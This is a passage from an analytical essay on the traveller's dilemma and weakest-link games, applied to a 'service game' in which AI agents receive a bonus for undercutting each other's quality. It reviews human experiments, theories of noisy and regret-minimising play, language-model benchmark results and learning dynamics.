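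Basu reports an average claim of 180 when the reward was 5 cents and 120 when it was 80 cents. The groups' averages moved further apart with practice. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) gives the averages for the last three rounds. The second and fourth columns below put these figures in terms of the service game.

| Reward R (cents) | Bonus 2R as a share of the range | Average claim in the last three rounds | Position in the range |
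|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 195 | 96% |
| 10 | 17% | 186 | 88% |
| 20 | 33% | 119 | 33% |
| 25 | 42% | 138 | 48% |
| 50 | 83% | 85 | 4% |
| 80 | 133% | 81 | 1% |

Claims fall as the reward rises, except between 20 and 25 cents, where they rise. Players with a small reward didn't learn to undercut with experience. Their average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, and stayed above 190 after that. Game theory as usually taught can't explain these results, because the equilibrium is the same whatever the size of the reward.

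For their 2001 paper, Goeree and Holt had 50 students, in 25 pairs, play the game only once at each of two rewards, 5 cents and 180 cents, with other games in between. Claims could range from 180 to 300 cents. Before choosing, each student worked through numerical examples to check that they understood the rules. With the large reward, close to 80% chose the equilibrium claim of 180, and the average was 201. With the small reward, roughly the same share chose the highest claim, 300, and the average was 280. Because the same students made both choices, misunderstanding of the game is unlikely to explain the high claims.

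In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) invited members of the Game Theory Society to play Basu's original version of the game, and 51 did. Each submitted one strategy, which would be matched against all the others, and a guess about the average strategy of the rest. One player, drawn at random, would win 20 times his or her average payoff. Of the 45 who named a single number, three claimed 2, ten claimed 100 and 23 claimed something from 95 to 99. According to *Iterated Regret Minimization*, the best claim was 97, which earned an average of $85.09, and the worst was 2, which earned $3.92. The player drawn had an average payoff of $85 and won $1,700.

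The stakes were fairly high for an experiment of this kind. With one chance in 51 of winning, each extra dollar of average payoff was worth about 39 cents to a player, compared with one cent per point in the Virginia experiments. Becker and colleagues read the results as a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure what sort of opponent they face. Most of the strategies they saw make sense in an equilibrium of that game, but claiming 2 doesn't. If more than about 2% of opponents will claim 100 regardless, a player should claim 99 rather than 2, even when expecting all the rest to claim 2. About a fifth of this group claimed 100.

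Between 2002 and 2004, Ariel Rubinstein, another game theorist, used a website to present the game to about 2,500 people in seven countries who were about to attend one of his lectures. He paid them nothing. Players could claim from $180 to $300, with a reward of $5. According to Basu's essay, 55% chose $300 and fewer than one in seven chose $180. Rubinstein suspected that $300 was an instinctive answer and that people who chose $295 to $299 had done some strategic thinking. Response times fit this. People who chose $295 to $299 took 96 seconds on average, while those who chose $300, or anything from $181 to $294, took about 70.

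A large reward for one player is also a large penalty for the other, so people might respond to it because they worry about their own penalty or because they expect the other player to be more aggressive. Basu, Becchetti and Stanca (2011), in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, separated the two explanations by changing each player's reward and penalty independently. Changing only a player's own reward and penalty had the same effect as changing both players'. The other player's reward and penalty mattered only when the player's own were low. So people mostly respond to their own potential gains and losses.

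More recent evidence shows a similar but weaker effect. Tong's *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2020) reports an experiment, conducted with David Freeman, in which 60 people at Simon Fraser University played 30 rounds without learning the results. The range of allowed claims varied from round to round, and the reward was 5 in the first and last ten rounds and 20 in the middle ten. On a scale from 0 for the lowest allowed claim to 1 for the highest, the average claims in the three blocks were 0.60, 0.48 and 0.62. The reward clearly matters, but even with a reward of 5, these players' claims stayed well below those of the Virginia students. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), from the laboratory that developed the Virginia experiments, still describes sharp deviations from equilibrium when the reward is low and convergence to it when the reward is high.

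### Noisy best replies

One possible reason the reward matters, even though undercutting is always the best reply, is that people make mistakes and the reward determines how much they lose by them. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey turned this idea into a theory called quantal response equilibrium. In this theory, players choose better options more often than worse ones, and each expects the other to err in the same way.

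In the usual version, the probability of choosing level c is proportional to exp(γU(c)), where U(c) is the expected payoff and γ (gamma) measures how precisely the player chooses. When γ = 0, all choices are equally likely. When γ = 1, an option with an expected payoff one point higher is chosen about 2.7 times as often. As γ grows without limit, errors disappear, and the only remaining outcome in the service game is (0,0).

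To see how this works on the table with levels 0 to 7, compare level c with the level just below it. Moving up gains one point of quality if the other agent is at c or higher. It costs half the bonus if the other agent is at c or at c − 1, because the mover then ties instead of winning, or loses instead of tying. So

U(c) − U(c − 1) = P(other at c or above) − (ε/2) × P(other at c or c − 1).

If the other agent's choices are spread out, they will often be well above c and rarely right next to it. A small bonus then matters little, and moving up is attractive. The agents' errors therefore reinforce each other, because when one agent sometimes chooses high levels, the other loses less by choosing them and so chooses them more often too. Goeree and Holt call this a snowball effect.

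Solving for the point at which each agent's probabilities are the right noisy response to the other's, with γ = 1, gives these results.

| Bonus | Most common level | Average level | Average service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If players make no errors, (0,0) is the only equilibrium in all three games. With errors of the same size in each game, the average level drops from 4.4 to 0.6 as the bonus rises. Claims followed the same pattern in the Virginia experiments, and Goeree and Holt report that claims in the last five rounds of the 1999 experiment were close to the theory's predictions.

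Quantal response equilibrium does much worse on people's first attempts. For the top level, the formula gives P(7) − (ε/2)(P(6) + P(7)), which is negative whenever ε is at least 2. Players should therefore choose 7 less often than 6, no matter how careless they are. But 55% of Rubinstein's respondents chose the highest number. In Tong and Freeman's experiment, 21% of all claims were exactly at the top of the range, 19% at the bottom and 6% in the middle. Tong points out that a quantal response equilibrium should produce a smooth spread of claims without such spikes. When she and Freeman looked for the model that best described each participant, quantal response equilibrium was the best for one person in 60.

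They classified 40% of their participants as not strategic. Most of these named the top or the middle of the range. Another 27% tended to name the bottom, either because they had worked out the equilibrium or because they liked the lowest number, and the data can't distinguish the two. The remaining third used level-k reasoning, which means they reasoned a few steps down from a starting point. For example, someone who expects 7 chooses 6, and someone who expects 6 chooses 5. Over half of this group started from the top and most of the rest from the middle. Much of the high quality that people would achieve in such a game may therefore come from habit rather than from errors in calculating the best reply.

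### Choosing to avoid regret

*Iterated Regret Minimization*, by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, starts from a player who has no idea what the other will do and wants to do reasonably well in any case. The regret of a choice is how much less it earns than the best reply to the other player's choice. The player picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. Halpern and Pass then repeat the step, assuming that both players will choose from the options left after the previous round.

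In the table with a bonus of 4, if one agent chooses 0 and the other chooses 7, the first agent gets 4 but could have had 10 by choosing 6, a regret of 6. If the first agent chooses 7 and the other chooses 5, the first agent gets 5 but could have had 8 by choosing 4, a regret of 3. The largest possible regrets are as follows:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
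| Largest regret, first round | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest regret, second round | – | – | – | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first round leaves levels 3 to 7. In the second round, the agents consider only those five levels, both as choices and as alternatives they might regret not choosing. Level 4 now has the smallest worst-case regret, so both agents choose it. In general, the predicted level is Q − ε + 1 when quality steps are 1 and the bonus is a whole number no larger than the range.

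The loss of quality therefore depends on the bonus, not the range. With a bonus of 4, the service loses three levels of quality whether the scale ends at 7 or at 400. In Basu's game the prediction is 97, which was also the claim that did best among the game theorists. For the 1999 experiment the rule gives 191, 181, 161, 151, 101 and 81, while the students' final averages were 195, 186, 119, 138, 85 and 81. The predictions are close at both ends and far too high in the middle. The theory describes people who know nothing about their opponents, so it is odd that it predicts final averages better than first choices. With a reward of 80 cents, claims in the first rounds averaged around 120 rather than the predicted 81.

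Halpern and Pass raise a more basic difficulty with their own theory. If both players know that the theory is correct, they should abandon it, because the best reply to 97 is 96, and on the small table the best reply to 4 is 3. Halpern and Pass answer that a player should mostly assume nothing about the other. The player gives only a very small weight to the possibility that the other is also minimising regret, a still smaller weight to the possibility that the other expects this of the player, and so on. This makes the theory consistent, but it then applies only to players who don't learn how others behave, and two agents that had met a hundred times should have learned this.

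The theory also predicts a single number, but people choose a range of numbers. Stopping after the first round helps a little, because every level from 3 to 7 is then equally good and picking 7 is not a mistake. On this reading, the ten game theorists who claimed 100 were being cautious in a sense.

Capraro (2013), in *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, arrives at similar figures by assuming that people forecast how the game would go if the players acted as a group, then choose claims that would do well under that forecast. The model predicts claims between 296 and 297 for Goeree and Holt's small reward. Capraro compares this with an observed average of 295, but Goeree and Holt reported 280, so the model fits their data less closely than the comparison suggests.

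### From claims to quality

People who played the service game with a small bonus would probably keep quality well above zero, at least on average. The evidence is best when the bonus is under a fifth of the range, which covers the most nearly aligned cases. The bonus in the published table is larger, at 57% of the range. This puts it between the 25-cent and 50-cent rewards in the Virginia experiment, where final claims had fallen to 48% and 4% of the range respectively. The comparison is rough, because a table with eight levels may feel different to players than a scale with 121.

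Average claims also overstate the quality of a service that is only as good as its weaker part, because one person who chooses the lowest level is enough to ruin the result. A population that seems mostly cooperative can therefore still deliver a rather unreliable service. Among Tong and Freeman's participants, 19% of claims were the lowest possible, so about a third of random pairs would include at least one such claim. Of the 45 game theorists who named one number, only three chose 2, but about 13% of random pairs would include at least one of them.

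The wording of the games might also affect how people play. In the traveller's dilemma the higher claimant pays a penalty, while in the service game a player only misses a bonus, and people may react differently to these even though the payoffs differ by a constant. They may also feel more generous towards users who need a good service than towards a fellow traveller whom an airline is compensating.

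Conitzer asks in his slides whether some human cognitive limitations prevent tragedies of this kind, and whether designers should, or could, replicate them in AI agents. His examples are the traveller's dilemma and Samuel Butler's remark that any fool can tell the truth but lying well takes some sense. He leaves the question open, and on the same slide he asks whether giving agents cooperative inclinations would be a real solution or wishful thinking.

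It depends on which limitation one copies. Random error works poorly. With the published bonus of 4 and γ = 1, noisy agents deliver an average service quality of 1.8, below the 2.2 that two agents would deliver by independently choosing among eight levels with equal probability. Minimising regret would do better, with a quality of 4, as long as the agents never learned to predict each other. The habit of naming the top of the range would do best. If its partner exploits it, an agent with that habit gets 6 instead of 9, which is still three times what it would get at (0,0).

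The game theorists' results also make it doubtful that limitations are the right thing to look for. All the game theorists could have worked through the argument for claiming 2, yet nearly all of them claimed something else. They seem to have kept their claims high because they accurately expected the others to do the same. To reproduce this, a designer would have to give agents that expectation about one another and keep it true, even for agents that somebody else had built.

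## What the minimum rule contributes, and the weakest-link game

Agents have to expect high quality from one another because neither can produce it alone. If one agent is at 7 and its partner is at 0, service quality is 0, and the agent at 7 cannot raise it. The bonus gives each agent a reason to choose a lower level than the other, and the minimum rule then leaves it no reason to go back up. Keeping the bonus and changing the rule would separate the two effects.

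### The same bonus under other rules

Suppose the levels still run from 0 to 7 and the bonus is still 4, but service quality is the average of the two levels. This might describe two agents that each answer half of the users' questions. At (7,7) each agent receives 9, as before. An agent that undercuts to 6 lowers service quality by only half a step, to 6.5, and receives 10.5. Undercutting a tie therefore gains 1.5, compared with 1 under the minimum rule, which makes the slide easier to start.

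The incentives change at the lowest level. If agent 2 is at 0, agent 1 gets 2 by matching it and 3.5 by choosing 7, so (0,0) is no longer an equilibrium. The best reply to any level above 0 is the level just below it, and the best reply to 0 is 7. Agents that took turns choosing their best reply would go down from 7 to 0, jump back to 7 and repeat. No pair of fixed levels is an equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium for both agents to pick each of the eight levels with equal probability. Every level then has an expected payoff of 5.5, so neither agent has a better choice, and service quality averages 3.5.

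Now suppose service quality is the higher of the two levels, as when two programs each translate a document and the doctor receives the better translation. If agent 2 is at 0, agent 1 gets 7 by choosing 7 and 2 by choosing 0. If agent 1 is at 7, agent 2 gets 11 at any lower level and 9 by matching. So (7,0) is an equilibrium with a service quality of 7. The agents may disagree about which should do the work, since one gets 7 and the other 11, but the users get the best service either way.

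| Service quality is | Best reply to 7 | Best reply to 0 | Equilibria in fixed levels | Service quality there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lower level | 6 | 0 | (0,0) | 0 |
| the average | 6 | 7 | none | – |
| the higher level | anything from 0 to 6 | 7 | one agent at 7, the other at 0 to 3 | 7 |

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, introduced this kind of comparison into the theory of public goods, goods that everyone in a community can use once someone supplies them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer added a weakest-link rule, which uses the smallest contribution, and a best-shot rule, which uses the largest.

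His ranking is the reverse of the one in the table. Compared with the sum, the weakest-link rule makes the shortage of the good considerably milder and the best-shot rule makes it worse. The rankings differ because people in Hirshleifer's setting pay for what they contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, someone who saves money by contributing less than the others also reduces what they themselves can use. Under the best-shot rule, they can leave the expense to somebody else. In the service game, agents pay nothing to choose a high level and only risk losing the bonus. Under the best-shot rule, just one agent has to give up the bonus for the users to get the best service.

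Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule could explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the three rules with players who contributed in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. The minimum rule is therefore harmful when combined with a reward for being lowest, not in general.

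### A rule that is only roughly a minimum

Few real services are exactly as good as their weakest part. A careful translator may notice that a transcript makes no sense and repair some of it. To allow for this, suppose the higher level counts for a share h of service quality and the lower level for the rest:

q = (1 − h) × lower level + h × higher level.

With h = 0 this is the minimum, and with h = ½ it is the average. If agent 2 is at 0, agent 1 gets ε/2 by matching it and hQ by going to the top. The pair (0,0) therefore stops being an equilibrium as soon as

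h > ε/(2Q).

In the published table, this requires a share of about 29%. With levels up to 400 and the same bonus of 4, a share of 0.5% is enough.

A larger share sets a floor on service quality. For h up to one half, an agent that moves from some level c to the top raises service quality by at least h(Q − c), whatever its partner does, and loses at most ε in bonus. If h(Q − c) is greater than ε, the top level strictly dominates c. Rational agents therefore never choose a level below Q − ε/h, so service quality can't fall below it either. With levels up to 400 and a bonus of 4, the floor is 200 when h is 2%, 360 when h is 10%, and 392 under the average rule. Each agent can rule out the lower levels from its own payoffs, without any beliefs about the other agent's rationality.

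Under the average rule, near alignment therefore limits the service's loss to at most twice the bonus, which is 2% of the range in this example, whereas under the exact minimum rule the service loses everything. In the published game, best replies run through all eight levels because the bonus is so large compared with the range that the floor lies below 0.

*Weak Links, Good Shots (2007)* finds that a similar softening matters in ordinary public-good games. The "weaker-link" rules it studies, which lie between the minimum and the sum, lead to a single equilibrium in fixed contributions, whereas the exact minimum can allow many, as in the weakest-link game below. Conclusions drawn from the exact minimum in either setting may not carry over to a service where good work in one part makes up for a little of the bad work in another. Before applying the service game to a real system, it would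 be worth measuring how much one agent's better contribution helps when the other's stays poor.

### What ties pay

The published game splits the bonus equally in a tie. If tied agents each received the full bonus instead, each would get q + ε, and an agent that undercut would get q − δ + ε. Undercutting would therefore lower the agent's payoff by δ, one step of quality, however large the bonus is. Every tie from (0,0) to (7,7) would then be an equilibrium.

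If each agent receives a share s of the bonus in a tie, the gain from undercutting is (1 − s)ε − δ. In the published game, this gain is 1 when s is one half and 3 when tied agents get nothing. It falls to 0 when s is three quarters, so ties would hold even if each agent received only 3 of the 4 bonus points.

Paying both agents the full bonus at a tie also means they no longer compete over a fixed total, since the bonus payments add up to 8 at a tie and 4 everywhere else. When a tie breaks, the agent that is now higher loses its 4 points and the other agent keeps its bonus.

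But the loss to the higher agent creates a different worry. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will choose either q or the level just below, and gives q a probability p. If it stays at q, it gains δ over moving down when the partner is at q and loses ε when the partner is one level lower. It should stay only if

p ≥ ε/(ε + δ),

which is 80% in the published game. An agent that isn't that sure of its partner will play safe and move down a step. If one agent does slip from 7 to 6, the other's best reply is to match it at 6, not to go to 5. A single mistake then costs one level and no more, but since neither agent gains by moving back up alone, the level stays lost.

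### More than two agents

A service may have many parts. Suppose n agents each supply one, service quality is the lowest of their levels, and those at the lowest level share the bonus equally. When all are tied at q, each receives q + ε/n. An agent that drops a step below the rest receives q − δ + ε, so its gain is

ε(n − 1)/n − δ,

and undercutting pays whenever

ε > δn/(n − 1).

For two agents, this is the familiar condition ε > 2δ. As the group grows, the right-hand side falls towards δ. The table uses the published bonus of 4 and a quality step of 1.

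| Agents | Bonus needed before undercutting pays | Gain from undercutting a tie | Each agent's payoff if all choose 7 | Each agent's payoff if all choose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 0.4 |

When all agents are tied, each has a smaller share of the bonus in a larger group, so it has more to gain by undercutting the others and taking the whole bonus. Undercutting gives up the same step of quality whatever the group's size. With a bonus of 1.5, two or three agents could hold a tie at the top, but with four, undercutting becomes profitable.

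When undercutting pays, the lowest level is again the only equilibrium in fixed levels, for the same reasons as with two agents.

Larger groups are also more likely to include someone who chooses low, for whatever reason. At the rate of lowest claims in Tong and Freeman's experiment, such a claim would spoil the result for about a third of random pairs but 88% of groups of ten.

### Low effort without a bonus

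The minimum rule can also lead to poor results when nobody gains by undercutting. In the weakest-link game, or minimum-effort game, each player chooses an effort and receives

a × (lowest effort in the group) − c × (own effort),

where a is greater than c. There is no bonus for being lowest, but effort has a cost.

Suppose everyone chooses the same effort. A player who drops a step saves c but loses the larger amount a. A player who goes up a step loses c and gains nothing, because the lowest effort hasn't changed. Every common effort level is therefore an equilibrium, and the highest is best for everyone. In the weakest-link game, a player who is certain that everyone else will choose 7 does best to choose 7, whereas in the service game, an agent that is certain its partner will choose 7 does best to choose 6. When players in the weakest-link game choose low effort, it is because they fear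 that someone else will.

How sure a player has to be follows from the payoffs. Going up a step costs c for certain and brings in a only if nobody else stays below the new level. If the probability of that is p, the step is worthwhile when pa is at least c, so when

p ≥ c/a.

If effort costs one percent of its benefit, for example, a one percent chance that the others will match it is enough to make high effort worthwhile. Players whose payoffs are close to the shared objective therefore need little trust to choose high effort, at least in pairs. In the service game, a small bonus does not mean that little trust is enough.

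The two games differ in this way because the saving in the weakest-link game is proportional to the cut in effort, while the lower-contributor bonus is fixed. The two hospitals that would each like to spend less on a joint service could be playing either game. If each saves whatever it doesn't spend, they are playing the weakest-link game and can sustain the best service. If the lower spender wins a fixed prize, such as first place in a ranking for economy, they are playing the service game.

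### Large groups and pairs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the standard experiments, and *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and learned only the group's lowest effort after each round. Each player earned 20 cents per unit of the group's lowest effort, paid 10 cents per unit of their own effort, and received a fixed 60 cents so that no payoff was negative.

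| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | is 4 | is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell fast. Within ten rounds, 72% of the players were choosing 1, and 1 was the most common choice in every group. Each player earned 70 cents or less per round, although they could all have earned $1.30.

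The experimenters then made effort free. This turned the game into the service game without a bonus, where only the minimum matters to anyone. In the first round after the change, 84% of the players chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost was restored, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The players clearly understood what was good for the group and chose it at once when it carried no risk. So the minimum rule on its own did not keep effort down, even among people who had just watched it collapse. But if each of 15 players had an independent 4% chance of choosing less than 7, at least one would do so almost half the time.

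Some of the same students later played in pairs, with effort still carrying a cost. When partners stayed together, 90% of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters formed new pairs every round, effort varied without a clear trend. Small groups evidently help, but they help much more when partners can respond to each other's earlier choices.

The payoffs explain much of the effect of group size. Each step up costs a player 10 cents and brings a benefit of 20 cents if everyone else goes at least as high, so a player should go up if the chance of that is at least 50%. In a pair, this requires only that the other player be at least 50% likely to go that high. In a group of 15, each of the 14 other players must be about 95% likely to do so, if their choices are independent.

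Crawford compares this with a model from evolutionary biology, in which players gradually switch to whatever has been earning more. He simplifies the game to two efforts, 1 and 2. Two players who both choose 2 get 2 each, two who both choose 1 get 1 each, and a player who chooses 2 when the other chooses 1 gets 0. Everyone choosing 2 is an equilibrium whether the players meet in random pairs or all play in one large group. In random pairs, high effort spreads as long as more than half of the population chooses it. In the large group, a single player who switches to 1 leaves everyone still choosing 2 with 0, and the population ends up at 1.

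A further set of experiments by the same three economists comes close to changing only the rule. Payoffs depended on the group's median effort, and players lost money for being far from it. A common effort of 7 again paid $1.30 and a common effort of 1 paid 70 cents. Groups of nine nearly always settled on the first round's median. Groups that started fairly high stayed fairly high, because one or two cautious players could not move the median. Under the minimum rule, the large groups all went down regardless of where they started. These results fit the weighted rule above, although the penalties for being far from the median also kept players together and may explain part of the stability.

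### Recovering from low effort

Since low effort in the weakest-link game comes from fear, a group can get out of it if everyone moves up together. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004 working paper, published in the American Economic Review in 2006) tested how to bring this about. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland formed "firms" of four and played for 30 rounds. Each chose how many of 40 weekly hours to work hard, in steps of ten. Each hour of hard work cost the student 5 points, and everyone in the firm earned a bonus of 6 points for each hour worked hard by the member who chose the fewest. (This bonus rewards good joint work, unlike the lower-contributor bonus in the service game.) After ten rounds, the lowest effort was 0 in 45 of the 58 firms.

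At a bonus of 6, a student should work an extra ten hours only if there is a probability of at least 5/6 that all three colleagues will too, which means that each must be about 94% reliable. In most firms the experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. At 14 the required probability falls to 5/14, or about 71% for each colleague. (The working paper gives 5/11 and 76%, but its own payoffs lead to the lower figures.)

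Of the 38 firms that were at 0 and received an increase, 15 had all four members at 40 hours by round 20, and 11 were still at 0. In firms with no increase, the lowest effort stayed flat. Surprisingly, the size of the increase didn't matter. Of these 38 firms, 8 of the 14 with the two smaller increases reached full effort, as did 7 of the 24 with the largest. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase works mainly as a signal to all four members at once that it is time to try again. Firms did better when several members responded together with a jump of at least 20 hours, since the others then tended to follow.

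The improvement often lasted after the experimenters reduced the incentive. In 19 firms they lowered the bonus after round 20, and in 10 of those firms the lowest effort was the same nine rounds later. Where the bonus went back to 6, average effort fell sharply but stayed above its starting level.

The students in the experiment could see every member's effort after each round, which made recovery easier than it might be elsewhere. Brandts and Cooper report from a related study that successful recoveries are much less common when students see only the lowest effort. A member who works hard in a failing firm then can't encourage the others, because they don't know about it.

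In the service game with the published payoffs, agents couldn't rely on a temporary push to keep quality up. Two agents at (7,7) would each gain a point by undercutting the other, however they got there. Members of a firm at full effort, by contrast, gain nothing by slipping back, because full effort is an equilibrium. Agents in the service game could use a signal to move up together, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to go one step lower than the other.

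### Language models in the weakest-link game

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the minimum-effort game in a wide-ranging test of language models, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 2. The game is one of four that measure whether agents can coordinate, and the score compares the agents' payoffs with the highest and lowest they could have obtained. Zhou and colleagues report that the models show very high "collective rationality" and lean more towards cooperation than people do. That finding covers all four games and tests of group decision-making, so it is rather weak evidence about the minimum rule specifically.

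The benchmark also uses two standards of rationality that would conflict in the service game. In games such as the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model scores higher the closer its play is to equilibrium, so defecting counts as rational. In the coordination games, a model scores higher for good joint results. Two agents that both chose 0 in the service game would get full marks by the equilibrium standard, but (0,0) is the worst pair of choices by the joint-results standard, and (7,7) is the best.

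*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 41 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, played six games, usually as two groups of five players over five rounds. In the weakest-link game, each of the ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort, minus its own effort. The models came within 20% of the best outcome in 64% of cases. Kumar and colleagues put the average effort of human groups at about 3 to 4 after five to ten rounds.

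There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The instructions told the players that everyone does best if all choose 10, which the students in Texas had to work out from a payoff table. Kumar and colleagues found no difference with a second wording, but that wording also presented high effort as the thing to coordinate on. Some of the smallest models averaged 9.9 or 10 in this game, and they also took nearly the maximum from a shared pool in a game where that was harmful. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fail to tell the games apart and default to extreme choices. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 distinguished the games better and chose more moderate efforts, between about 6 and 9.5. High effort from a model may therefore be a habit of naming large numbers, much like the one that kept many people's claims high in the traveller's dilemma.

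The measure is also the players' average effort, which can mislead under a minimum rule. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, which is within 20% of the best. But the lowest effort is 0, and the nine players who chose 10 each receive a payoff of −10.

Every common effort level is an equilibrium of this game. If all ten players choose the same effort e, each receives e, and a player who alone moves one step in either direction receives e − 1. Kumar and colleagues state this correctly in the main text, but their summary table gives only 0, and they explain in the caption that it lists only the risk-dominant equilibrium. This choice affects how one reads the results, because they treat play near the listed equilibrium as a sign of individualism and play near the best outcome as a sign of cooperation. In this game, even a completely selfish player will choose 10 if they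 expect the others to do so.

The same models did far worse in games where private and common interests conflict. In the shared-pool game, a player gains 1 from each token it takes and loses 0.3 through reduced regrowth, so it always gains by taking more. Only 0.5% of results were close to the best. In a public-goods game, where players gain by keeping their own tokens, the figure was 2.4%. The service game has a smaller temptation of the same kind, 1 point on top of 9 at a tie. The high efforts in the weakest-link game don't show that a model would resist it.

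Kumar and colleagues also had teams of each model analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but their reports were lower in quality and less complete. The associations with accuracy and lower quality held up in a second version of the analysis, but the one with completeness did not. The reports came from a chain of teams in which later teams could send poor work back for another attempt. Teams could therefore use some of the budget to repair a weak contribution, which isn't possible in the weakest-link game.

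## Whether learning agents end at the lowest quality

Agents that supply a service repeatedly can adjust their quality based on what they earn. Conitzer and Oesterheld claim that typical learning algorithms that use only the agent's own payoff would converge to (0,0). They name no-regret learning, Q-learning with random exploration, and gradient ascent, but give no proof. The claim is true of some versions of these methods and false of others. Even where it is true, convergence can take longer than any real service would last.

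### Repeated best replies

The simplest learner chooses the best reply to its partner's last level. If both agents start at 7 and update at the same time, they move to (6,6), then (5,5), and reach (0,0) after seven rounds.

Wang, Kong and colleagues (2022) prove in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* that, wherever such a process starts, it never needs more rounds than deleting dominated choices does. If the partner's current level has survived some number of rounds of deletion, the best reply to it survives at least one more.

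An agent that doesn't know the payoff table has to find its best reply by trial. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, one agent tries every level while its partner keeps its level fixed, and then they swap. With exact payoffs, the service game would need 8 × 2 × 7 = 112 trials. The guarantee covers agents that take turns learning to undercut each other, but most learning agents don't keep their levels fixed while others learn.

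### Populations and gradients

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describe a large population in which successful choices spread. Let x(c) be the share of the population at level c, U(c) the average payoff at that level, and Ū the average payoff across the population. Then x(c) grows at the rate U(c) − Ū.

Wang and colleagues credit Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) with showing that these dynamics remove every choice that repeated deletion removes. For the service game, the result must include choices dominated only by a mixture of other choices, such as level 7. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) cites older theorems by Nachbar and by Samuelson and Zhang, but these cover only dominance by a single choice. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves the version that includes dominance by mixtures for a large family of learning rules.

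The proof is short for level 7. The mixture of 6, 4, 2 and 0 that dominates it earns at least 0.1 more than 7 whatever the partner does. Therefore the quantity

0.85 ln x(6) + 0.05 [ln x(4) + ln x(2) + ln x(0)] − ln x(7)

rises by at least 0.1 per unit of time. The logarithm of a share can't exceed 0, so the quantity can keep rising only if x(7) shrinks towards 0. Once 7 is rare, the same argument applies to 6, and so on down. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) finds that dominated choices still die out when agents observe their payoffs with random errors, though its theorem doesn't say how fast.

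Simulations in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler’s Dilemma* agree with the theory as long as nothing disturbs the population. However, when 70% of offspring switch to another claim at random, the most common claim in Basu's game settles at 96, though this is an extremely high rate of random switching.

The same paper describes a more plausible learner, which compares its current claim with one randomly drawn alternative and tends to switch if the alternative would have paid more. When both players claim 95, the only better alternative is 94, which is drawn about once in a hundred tries. A player claiming 10 against 95 finds an improvement with most draws. Claims therefore stay near the top when the reward is low. An agent discovers the undercut only by trying the claim one step down, and some search methods don't do that often.

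Gradient ascent can mean two things here. In the first, an agent adjusts the probabilities with which it chooses the levels. Its expected payoff is the sum of each level's probability times U(c), so the slope for each probability is that level's U(c), and the agent shifts probability towards levels with high payoffs. The 2014 theorem covers the continuous-time version of this rule, which leads to the lowest quality.

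An agent may instead treat its quality as a single continuous number and move it in whichever direction raises its payoff. The bonus jumps at a tie, so it doesn't affect the slope the agent follows. An agent below its partner gains a point for every point of quality it adds, while an agent above its partner gains or loses nothing by moving a little. Under this kind of gradient ascent, the lower agent therefore raises its quality until it matches the higher one's, and both stop there without either having lowered its quality.

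Random experimentation brings the bonus back into view. Suppose two agents have the same average level, well away from the ends of the scale, and each varies its quality around that average independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small rise in one agent's average raises expected service quality by half as much, because that agent is the lower one half the time. It also reduces the agent's expected bonus at the rate ε/(2σ√π). Both agents therefore drift down if

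ε > σ√π, or about 1.77σ.

With a bonus of 4, quality falls when the spread of the agents' experiments is below about 2.3 levels and rises when it is wider. Designers often have agents narrow their experiments as they learn, so quality might rise for a while and then start to fall.

### No regret does not mean low quality

An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single choice would have earned it in hindsight and what it actually earned, averaged over the rounds. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews methods that bring regret down to zero whatever the other players do. The best known is exponential weights. After each round the agent sees what every choice would have paid, and it then picks each choice with a probability that grows exponentially with that choice's total payoff so far. With k choices, payoffs between 0 and h, and n rounds,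 a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most

2h √(ln k / n).

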